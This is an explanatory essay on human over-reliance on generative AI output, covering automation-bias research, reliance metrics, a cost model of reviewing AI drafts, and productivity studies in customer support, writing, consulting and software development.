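# Human Review and the Economic Benefits of Generative AI: When People Over-Rely on AI Outputs

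## What is over-reliance on AI, and how is it measured?

Generative AI is software that produces new material on request, such as text, computer code, images and audio. The best-known kind is the large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and writes its answers one fragment at a time. Office workers use these models to draft letters and contracts, summarise files, write code and answer technical questions, and usually get a draft within seconds or minutes. Some drafts are wrong, so the value of this speed depends partly on whether someone notices the wrong ones in time and how much work it takes to find them.

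Poor human work often has visible flaws, such as gaps in a memo, missing sums or hedged claims. A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, so both have the same grammar, tidy layout and confident tone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes the models as still prone to output that is fluent but factually wrong. If a model summarises a lease and gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 60, a reviewer can't find the error by rereading the summary and has to check the lease. Many readers skip that step. Earlier research summarised in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

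The difficulty of a task is a poor guide to where an AI system will make errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, called the performance of leading systems "jagged". In February 2026, these systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled with some things that look easier, such as recovering from a basic mistake partway through a long task. A reviewer who sees that a model got a hard passage right therefore cannot assume that it also got an easier one right.

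Human review means that a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action before it is used or carried out. For example, a solicitor might read an AI's draft contract before sending it, or a programmer might answer an approval prompt, which is a request to allow one action by an AI agent (a system that runs commands or edits files as well as answering questions). Human oversight is broader and covers who may check, correct, stop or override the system, and how much time and authority they have to do so.

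A system can have human oversight without human review. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which one version of an automated aid required review, repairing a faulty life-support system only after the operator had confirmed its diagnosis. The paper also describes an older design, by Lorenz and colleagues, in which the aid went ahead unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval. The operator's power to stop the aid was a form of oversight, but the aid could act without anyone having checked anything. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, ties successful deployment to how AI systems and the people responsible for operating them depend on each other. Even a careful reviewer offers little protection if they have two minutes per document and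 no power to reject it.

### Automation bias

In the 1990s, long before today's language models, the psychologists Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied over-reliance on machines among pilots in highly automated cockpits. Their research programme named automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when an accounts clerk pays an invoice because the software has marked it as approved, although the purchase order on the desk shows a smaller sum. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a bank's compliance officer lets a suspicious transfer through because no alert appeared.

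Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates over-reliance on machines from general carelessness. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on target while responding to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also issued six wrong directives that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

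The aided group still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68 for the unaided group. But the aid also led people into errors in the same session that they would hardly ever have made alone.

Some people over-rely on an automated aid because they don't check its output, but others check and still miss the error. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system and warned those who would have an aid to check its diagnoses. The aid was right 18 times and then wrong once. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without one identified the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These 11 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and Manzey and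 colleagues suggest that some of them looked at the readings without taking them in. Similarly, in the cockpit research, pilots who described their decisions afterwards "remembered" expected cues that had not been there.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) later brought together two separate lines of research, one on people who monitor a machine too little and one on people who take its advice too readily. How far these findings apply to generative AI is an empirical question. The students in both experiments were novices, and professionals know more. But the students could find the right answer in seconds from gauges or readings, and someone checking ten pages of fluent prose seldom has anything as convenient.

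### Over-reliance, under-reliance and two rates

Over-reliance occurs when a person accepts a particular AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance when a person rejects or ignores one that is right. Automation bias, by contrast, is a tendency, and over-reliance can occur without it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes errors that follow a pattern people can recognise from errors that are random. If every error were random, the best policy would be to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average, and judging case by case would gain nothing. Review can improve on that policy only where people have some way to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

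To measure how well people tell them apart, Schemmer and colleagues use a procedure in two steps. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. From the two answers they calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

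A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who accepts every AI output scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

Both rates exclude cases where the person's first answer and the AI's were both right or both wrong. If a doctor thinks a mole is harmless, the AI agrees, and the doctor's final answer is "harmless", nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or on their own judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures in the same way, because cases without initial disagreement do not clearly show reliance. When both are wrong at first and the person then reaches the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues regard the result as collaboration, since the person followed neither the advice nor their own first judgement.

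An invented example shows the arithmetic. A reviewer decides 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 70 of them before seeing the AI's answers.

| Reviewer's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What the reviewer does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 16 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
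| Total | | 100 | | 80 |

RAIR is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and RSR is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Accuracy rose from 70 to 80, but a manager who sees only that figure will not learn that the reviewer abandoned 6 correct answers and ignored 4 useful corrections.

If the reviewer changes nothing when they and the AI agree, the final number of right answers is 60 + (20 × RAIR) + (10 × RSR), here 60 + 16 + 4 = 80. A reviewer who approved all 100 AI answers unread would also get 80, from 60 + 20 + 0. The two reviewers have the same accuracy but different rates (RAIR of 0.8 and RSR of 0.4 for the first, 1 and 0 for the second). The first reviewer could get at most 90, by choosing correctly every time. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. The first reviewer does not meet that standard, because the AI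 alone also got 80 answers right.

Measured rates vary a good deal between studies. In the experiment that introduced the two rates, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, so under-reliance was the bigger problem. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues found a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%.

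Because RAIR and RSR count only disagreements, they leave out the ten cases in the table's fourth row, where the reviewer and the AI are both wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used RAIR and RSR or something close to them, and ten used an older approach that counts any acceptance of a wrong AI answer as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. Two papers could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. The invented reviewer accepted 16 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, which is a rate of 80% under the older approach. Under the newer one, the rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

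RSR is the better measure of whether the AI led people to abandon correct answers. An employer who wants to know how many errors reach the customer needs the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. Here it is only 4 out of 20.

### What a test of over-reliance needs

Researchers can call an acceptance wrong only if they have a right answer to compare it with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and the same is true of plenty of office work, such as a marketing plan or a letter of condolence. For such work, researchers can study whether people follow an AI, but not whether they over-rely on it in the strict sense.

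Researchers also need to know what people would have done without the AI. They can record each person's unaided answer, as Schemmer and colleagues did, or run a comparison group that has no AI, as Skitka and Manzey did. Otherwise, a wrong final answer could be a mistake the person would have made anyway. If half of Manzey's unaided students had also misdiagnosed the fault, the aided groups' errors would have been weak evidence of over-reliance. Recording an unaided answer first shows whether each person changed it after seeing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this method. But it is slightly artificial, because people at work often read the AI's draft before they have formed a view. Committing to an answer first may make them more critical than they would otherwise be.

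Errors that researchers plant by hand can be much easier or much harder to spot than the tool's own mistakes, and in either case the result is weak evidence about the tool in use. Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI. Studies can also show errors more often than the tool makes them. Schemmer and colleagues used a real classifier that was right 86% of the time, but they chose the hotel reviews so that participants saw it fail in half the cases. This affects RAIR and RSR less than overall accuracy, because each rate already fixes who was right and who was wrong, but people may still grow warier of a tool that fails half the time. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, who may lack both a professional's knowledge and reasons to care.

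Studies also need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, because an overall score can improve even when people catch no more errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

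Many studies ask people how much they trust the AI, which is much easier than the methods above. But trust is an attitude, and it can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides to take the adviser's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what people said about their reliance on an AI system with how often they agreed with its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the survey answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people over-rely on the AI, because someone who follows a good tool most of the time may or may not notice when it fails.

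The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid, guessing on average that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. They still followed most of the incorrect ones.

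## Why do the economic gains depend on checking the output?

An AI draft saves its user work immediately, but the loss from an error in it usually comes later and may fall on someone else. A simple model of one task shows how the work saved, the loss from errors and the effort of review are related.

### The net gain from one task

Suppose an office uses AI to draft a routine document, and each draft is either right or wrong. The dollar amounts and rates below are invented.

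| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Value of the work the AI saves | $60 |
| p | Probability that the output is right | 0.9 |
| r | Cost of reviewing one output | $10 |
| d | Detection rate, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches | 0.8 |
| f | Cost of fixing an error the reviewer has caught | $40 |
| L | Missed-error cost, the loss when someone uses a wrong output without catching the error | $500 |

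Without review, the office saves S on every draft and loses L on each wrong one. Its average net gain per draft is

S − (1 − p)L

which comes to 60 − (0.1 × 500), or $10. With review, the office also pays r for every draft, but it now pays only f for the errors the reviewer catches and L for the rest:

S − r − (1 − p)[df + (1 − d)L]

This comes to 60 − 10 − 0.1 × (32 + 100), or $36.80. Subtracting the first formula from the second shows when review is worth its cost:

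r < (1 − p) × d × (L − f)

The right-hand side is the loss that review prevents. In the example, the reviewer catches an error in 8 drafts out of 100, and each catch turns a $500 loss into a $40 repair. That prevents an average loss of $36.80 per draft, well above the $10 cost of review. (It matches the net gain only because of the numbers chosen.)

If the reviewer catches only 15% of the errors, the net gain falls to $6.90 per draft, less than the $10 the office would have made without review. Reading each draft still costs $10 but prevents only $6.90 of losses. The break-even detection rate is about 22%, slightly higher than that of the invented reviewer in the previous section, who caught 4 of 20 wrong answers. The aided students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment had a detection rate of 57%, which would give this office a net gain of about $26 per draft.

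The missed-error cost, L, determines whether the office should use the AI. Without review, the office starts to lose money on AI drafts once L passes $600. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, it still gains until L reaches $2,340, so between those two figures the whole economic gain depends on review. A reviewer who catches only 15% of errors is better than none only when L is above about $707, and by then writing the document by hand is cheaper than using the AI with or without that reviewer.

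A more reliable AI weakens the case for reviewing everything. If p rises to 0.99 and the reviewer still catches 80% of errors, review is worth its cost only if L exceeds $1,290. With L at $500, the office gains $55 per draft without review and $48.68 with it. An office that handles both routine letters and large contracts could send the letters without review and check any document where a mistake would cost more than $1,290.

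### What the model leaves out

People make mistakes without AI too. If a worker writing the document by hand would make the same $500 mistake 4% of the time, using the AI also avoids an average loss of $20. The net gain from using the AI therefore rises by $20 with or without review, which can change the decision to use the AI but not the decision to review its drafts.

Reviewers also reject good output, which affects whether review is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of correct drafts and spends $40 redoing each one. When the AI is right 90% of the time, this costs an average of $3.60 per draft and reduces the net gain from $36.80 to $33.20. When the AI is right 99% of the time, it costs $3.96, while catching real errors saves only $3.68, so review would lose money even if the reviewer worked for free. Under-reliance becomes more expensive as AI improves because reviewers have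 more correct work to reject and fewer errors to catch.

The model also gives every error the same cost. A reviewer who catches eight errors out of ten has not prevented 80% of the losses if the eight are misspelled names and the other two are wrong payment dates. Nor are r and d independent, since a reviewer with twenty minutes will usually find more errors than a reviewer with two minutes. The formulas give averages, so a small firm that could not survive one very large loss may sensibly pay for more review than they indicate.

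### Estimates for the whole economy

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity have the same problem on a larger scale. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used conversations with Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic, to estimate how much widespread AI use could add to US labour productivity growth. For each kind of task, Claude estimated how long a person would need with and without AI. The researchers then combined the time savings, giving more weight to tasks that account for more of total wages. The speedups alone implied an extra 1.8 percentage points of growth a year for ten years.

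The report acknowledges that the gains will be smaller if workers have to validate the output. To see how much this matters, Appel and colleagues multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate on it. The estimate fell to 1.2 percentage points a year with data from Claude's chat service, and to 1.0 with data from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. An extra percentage point a year would still return US productivity growth to its rates in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

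Weighting by success counts a failed task as saving no time, but it doesn't subtract the time someone spends discovering the failure or the damage done when nobody discovers it. In the one-task model, this method multiplies S by p and gives $54, while the true net gain is $10 without review and $36.80 with it. Anthropic said its earlier estimates did not include the time workers spend checking or refining AI output, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*.

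Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the success rates depend on how well it recognises its own failures. Many failures are also obvious to the user, as when a program won't run. A 66% success rate therefore does not mean that 34% of outputs contain a hidden error.

The data suggest that the biggest time savings come with somewhat lower reliability. In the chat data, Claude sped up tasks with college-level prompts by a factor of 12, compared with 9 for high-school-level ones. But it succeeded on 66% of the college-level tasks, compared with 70% of those requiring less than a high school education. In the API data, success fell more steeply with task length, from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for those that would take five hours or more. Peter McCrory, one of the report's lead authors, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says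 job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can put together a broad overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

How much the tasks in a job depend on each other matters about as much as reliability. The main estimates count a gain on one task in full even if the rest of the job is as slow as before. When Appel and colleagues assumed that tasks depend heavily on each other, the success-weighted estimates fell to 0.8 points for chat and 0.6 for the API. Their example is a teacher who prepares lessons faster but spends just as long in the classroom. Review is a likely bottleneck too, since a lawyer who gets a contract drafted in one minute still has to read it at the old speed.

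All these figures come from conversations in November 2025, which mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Anthropic noted in its summary. Much stronger models have come out since, and better models would raise both the time savings and the success rates. Anthropic's March and June 2026 reports in the same series did not revise the growth estimate. The March report did show that success depends partly on the user. People who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or 3 to 4 points after adjustments for the task and other differences.

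In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three possible paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for Anthropic. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. This is a scenario for GDP, not an estimate of labour productivity, so it does not replace the January figures. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far".

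### How much time goes on rework

Employee surveys give a rough idea of how much time goes into the review and repair that the growth estimates leave out. In November 2025, Workday (2026), a company that sells software for managing staff and finances, commissioned a survey of 3,200 full-time employees who used AI and worked at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these, 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Workday reported that nearly 40% of the time saved went on rework, including correcting errors, rewriting text and verifying outputs. At that rate, an employee who saves five hours a week has a net saving of about three.

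These are employees' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI. Workday also has an interest in the result. In its press release, the company blames "generic tools" for the rework and presents its own products as the alternative.

Even if the 40% figure is accurate, it covers only part of the loss. Employees can report the time they spend checking and fixing output (r and f in the model), but not the errors they never noticed. The same limit applies to the Claude users in Anthropic's June survey, 86% of whom reported gains in speed and 69% gains in quality.

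Time spent on rework is not necessarily wasted, and a low figure for rework could mean either that the AI makes few errors or that nobody is checking for them. In the one-task example with a good reviewer, review and repairs take $13.20 of the $60 saved, or 22%. An office that cut this to zero by abandoning review would look more efficient in a survey like Workday's, but its net gain would fall from $36.80 to $10.

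### When it is cheaper not to check

The one-task model takes the cost of review as given. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) ask what happens to an economy when the cost of producing work falls much faster than the cost of checking it. Their paper is theoretical, and its main argument depends on two costs that vary by task.

The cost to automate a task depends on its complexity divided by the available computing power and recorded knowledge, so it falls for every task as computing power grows. The cost to verify a task is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the decision was sound. Catalini and colleagues count this waiting time as a cost because the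 person who approved the work remains responsible for it throughout. Their cost to verify is therefore broader than r, which covers only reviewing.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a human worker. It can afford to verify the result when that costs less than the most it would be willing to spend on checking. These two tests divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
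|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Short pieces of code with good tests belong in the Safe Industrial Zone. The share of all tasks in that zone is the "verifiable share", which in the model limits how much useful work AI can contribute. Corporate strategy could end up in the Runaway Risk Zone, because an AI system can write a persuasive plan that improves the next quarter's figures but has flaws that may not appear for years. More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top, but not from the right-hand column to the left.

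A firm may rationally use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone because it does not bear the full cost of the errors. In the one-task example, suppose a wrong document still causes a $500 loss, but the firm bears only $100 of it and its customers bear the other $400. The firm then gains $50 per draft without review and $44.80 with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors. When customers' losses are included, the gain is $10 without review and $36.80 with it. Skipping review therefore earns the firm an extra $5.20 per draft but leaves its customers $32 worse off.

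Catalini and colleagues add that checking also benefits other firms, which can reuse the tools and safety knowledge it produces. A firm that pays for checking gets only part of this benefit, so it checks less than would be best for everyone. They expect firms to keep paying for expert review where they are liable for failures or face strict regulation, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Where neither applies, they propose stricter liability and compulsory insurance to make firms bear more of the loss. In the example, review becomes worthwhile for the firm once the firm bears at least $165 of the $500 loss.

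The model by Catalini and colleagues probably overstates how much a lack of checking limits the gains. In its production formula, unverified AI work adds nothing to productive capacity, even when it is correct. But if an office uses 100 unreviewed drafts and 99 are right, it has 99 usable documents, and in the one-task model it gains $55 per draft. Unchecked output has little or no value only if errors are frequent or very expensive. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this elsewhere in their model, where the harm from unverified AI falls to zero if the AI does exactly what people intend.

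### Can checking get much cheaper?

The argument also depends on human checking remaining expensive. Catalini and colleagues give two main reasons to expect this. People have a fixed number of hours, and experience takes years to build, even longer if AI takes over the junior work where people used to gain it. Hiring better experts may not lower the cost. If one expert checks twice as fast as another but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

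Part of this assumption is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues define human verification as covering only what people cannot yet measure. Once a program can do a check automatically, as with a software test, they reclassify it as ordinary production work. The remaining human checks will therefore always look expensive, because the cheap ones are no longer counted among them. The effect on a firm depends on how much of its work still needs these expensive checks, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

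In some fields, the gains may depend very little on human review. Catalini and colleagues themselves describe cases of "easy verification", such as protein structures and mathematical proofs, where checking an answer is much easier than working out how the AI found it. A program can check every step of a proof, although a person still has to confirm that it proves the theorem they wanted.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reaches a similar boundary using a different model. It divides the human work on an AI-assisted task into specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into parts. If people must inspect some fixed fraction of the output, a task twice as large takes about twice as much human effort, however capable the AI is. But automated tests and formal proofs can keep the human effort of checking roughly constant as the output grows, though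 no such test exists for strategy, design and most writing.

Even when human effort grows in proportion to output, the effort needed per unit can fall substantially. In Liang's simulations, a more capable AI reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision on tasks with the same amount of novelty. Human checking can therefore remain a bottleneck while taking less than half as much effort per decision as before. These figures are results of the model, not evidence about actual workplaces, because Liang assumed the AI's capabilities and how much effort checking requires.

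A firm can also have one AI system check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because two systems with similar training may miss the same errors. The risk is real, but they assume a large penalty for shared errors without measuring it. Even a poor automated checker can be worthwhile if it is cheap enough. In the one-task example, a checker that costs $1 per draft and catches only 30% of errors gives a net gain of $22.80, which is better than no review or the $10 human reviewer who catches 15%. The danger is that the firm believes its checker catches 80% of errors and uses it on documents where a missed error would cost thousands of dollars.

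At Anthropic, the output of AI agents has grown faster than employees can read it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half of their working week. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output", which fits the prediction of Catalini and colleagues. Yet as agents spread, the company also produced more code per person and processed more contracts. This is a company's account of itself, and an AI maker is not a typical employer, but it suggests that output can keep rising for some time after people can no longer read all of it.

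Employees at Anthropic responded by monitoring the agents' pipelines and building tools to make the agents' work more visible. Catalini and colleagues also recommend such tools, which condense an AI system's work so that an expert can take it in quickly. They lower the cost of review, but a person who reads a summary may miss errors they would have found in the full output. In the one-task example, a tool that halves the cost of review to $5 leaves the office better off only if the reviewer still catches more than about 69% of the errors.

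## In which sectors has generative AI raised output, and who did the checking?

The best evidence on how AI affects output at work comes from customer support, professional writing, management consulting and software development. In most of these studies, researchers compared work done with and without an AI tool, and the person using the tool was also the first to check the work. The fields differ in how long a check takes (r in the one-task model) and how large a loss an uncaught error causes (L).

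### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to customer support workers during live chats. A large business software company introduced it mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Workers got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it. The data cover 5,172 workers and about 3 million chats.

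Access to generative AI raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 15%, from an average of about two. The share of chats resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed, so on average the extra speed did not come from worse answers. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

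The worker checked each suggestion and could send it, edit it or ignore it. This takes seconds, because the suggestion is short and concerns a problem the worker is already discussing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that giving workers the final say makes irrelevant or incorrect replies less likely to reach customers, though they did not test this. The software also offered no suggestion on topics where it had too little training data. Customers can catch errors too, since someone who still can't log in will say so. Most errors that get past the worker probably add only a few minutes to the chat.

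*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised experiment from early 2024 on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's shopping platform. For four weeks, 2,895 support workers had an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, while 3,045 worked without it. All the workers had been in the job for less than a year.

The gains were much smaller than in the American study. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, and access did not detectably change that rate. Low use explains part of the difference between the studies. On an average day, a worker with access used a suggestion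 in only 29% of chats.

When workers used a suggestion, they sent it unedited about three times as often as they edited it. Unedited use grew over the four weeks, while edited use stayed flat. Workers may have become less attentive, or they may have read the suggestions and found them correct. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many of the suggestions were wrong.

With the assistant, workers whose ratings were in the top fifth before the experiment received lower ratings and had more repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted their routine. These workers handled several chats at once, and using the AI lengthened the time they spent away from each one. If that is right, an AI tool can lower the quality of a person's work even when its suggestions are fine.

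### Professional writing

The best-known experiment on writing dates from the first months of ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and short reports, and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time on average, and graders scored their work 18% higher.

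In simple writing experiments, the writers checked their own work, and it isn't clear how much checking they did. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) warn in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a brief for the International Labour Organization, that much of the speed gained in these experiments may come from "passive pasting", or handing in the AI's text with minimal changes. They think this is most likely among less skilled workers on tasks where the AI's text is already good enough.

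Rereading a one-page press release takes only a couple of minutes, but an error in the experiment also did almost no harm, because no customer or journalist would act on the text. The graders' scores measured how good the writing seemed to a reader, not the loss a false statement would cause. The experiment is therefore good evidence about S, the value of the work saved, but weak evidence about L. At a real company, a press release with the wrong price could easily cost more than the half hour saved was worth.

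Pasting AI output is also a poor strategy for experts. Merola and colleagues cite experiments on creative and specialist writing in which AI reduced originality, or in which experts produced worse work because they stayed too close to the AI's first suggestion.

### Management consulting

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

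In the working paper, consultants worked on 18 realistic tasks that suited the model. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. The researchers also chose one task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, which contained details that changed the answer. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it.

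The consultants had everything they needed to catch the error, as did the students in the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues. But here, a consultant had to read the interview notes about as carefully as someone doing the analysis alone to see that the AI's recommendation was wrong, which would have used up most of the time saved. The mistake harmed no client in the experiment, but in a real project the client might have put money into the wrong part of its business.

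The researchers picked the task to defeat the model, so the 19-point drop does not measure how often AI misleads consultants. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its failure on this task is a poor guide to where today's models go wrong. The result still shows that some consultants accepted a wrong answer from AI that they would otherwise have avoided, since most of the comparison group solved the problem unaided.

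### Software development

Software ought to be one of the easier fields for review because automated tests can check the code. On many projects, a developer also submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change is added to the shared code.

But AI made experienced developers slower in a trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

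Checking accounted for a large part of the slowdown, but probably not all of it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. In a sample of screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, this work takes about 11 minutes. Without it, the task would still have taken around 108 minutes.

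These projects had strict standards, and another developer typically reviewed the finished change. Becker and colleagues also counted the time spent on revisions after that review. Their trial's completion times therefore included most of the developer's work to get the change right, unlike those in the writing experiment.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. A negative figure in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

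| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of any improvement. The main problem with the experiment was that developers did not want to work without AI. More of them declined to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said it had led them to hold back some tasks. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was larger than its figures show. It also judged that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

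Faster coding can also shift work to the colleagues who review the code. In Becker and colleagues' trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports newer data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. By May 2026, its panel covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output.

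If that pattern is general, colleagues may be spending more time reviewing code, which offsets part of the time developers save writing it, and some errors are getting past both the developer and the reviewer. But the data come from a vendor, and teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Bugs per developer may have risen partly because each developer produced more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain that way, unless pull requests also became bigger.

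The harm from a missed error varies more in software than in the other three fields. A bug that breaks a test delays its author by a minute, while one that reaches customers can take down a service or expose their data. An average productivity figure for developers therefore leaves out much of what an employer needs to know.

### The pattern across studies

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined results from 45 papers. Their preferred estimate is that using generative AI raises productivity on a task by about 17%. This may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. One standard correction for that bias lowers the estimate to 7.4%, while another leaves it at about 17%. The studies also vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one job, and all of them tested models from 2025 or earlier.

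In *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship*, a 2025 review of experiments for the OECD, Calvino, Reijerink and Samek found that the benefit depends on the task and the user's experience. The OECD's account of the findings lists users' "ability to evaluate outputs" among the factors that affect gains. In the ILO brief, Merola and colleagues similarly conclude that results in complex work depend on whether workers can judge when the AI is reliable. They cite a study of mathematical problem-solving in which AI lowered performance when users could not detect its errors.

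The ability to spot bad suggestions seems to matter less in simple work. In the American support study, the weakest workers gained the most, although they were presumably the worst at it. That makes sense if the assistant's suggestions were usually better than what they would have written, as with the reviewer in the first section who gained by approving everything.

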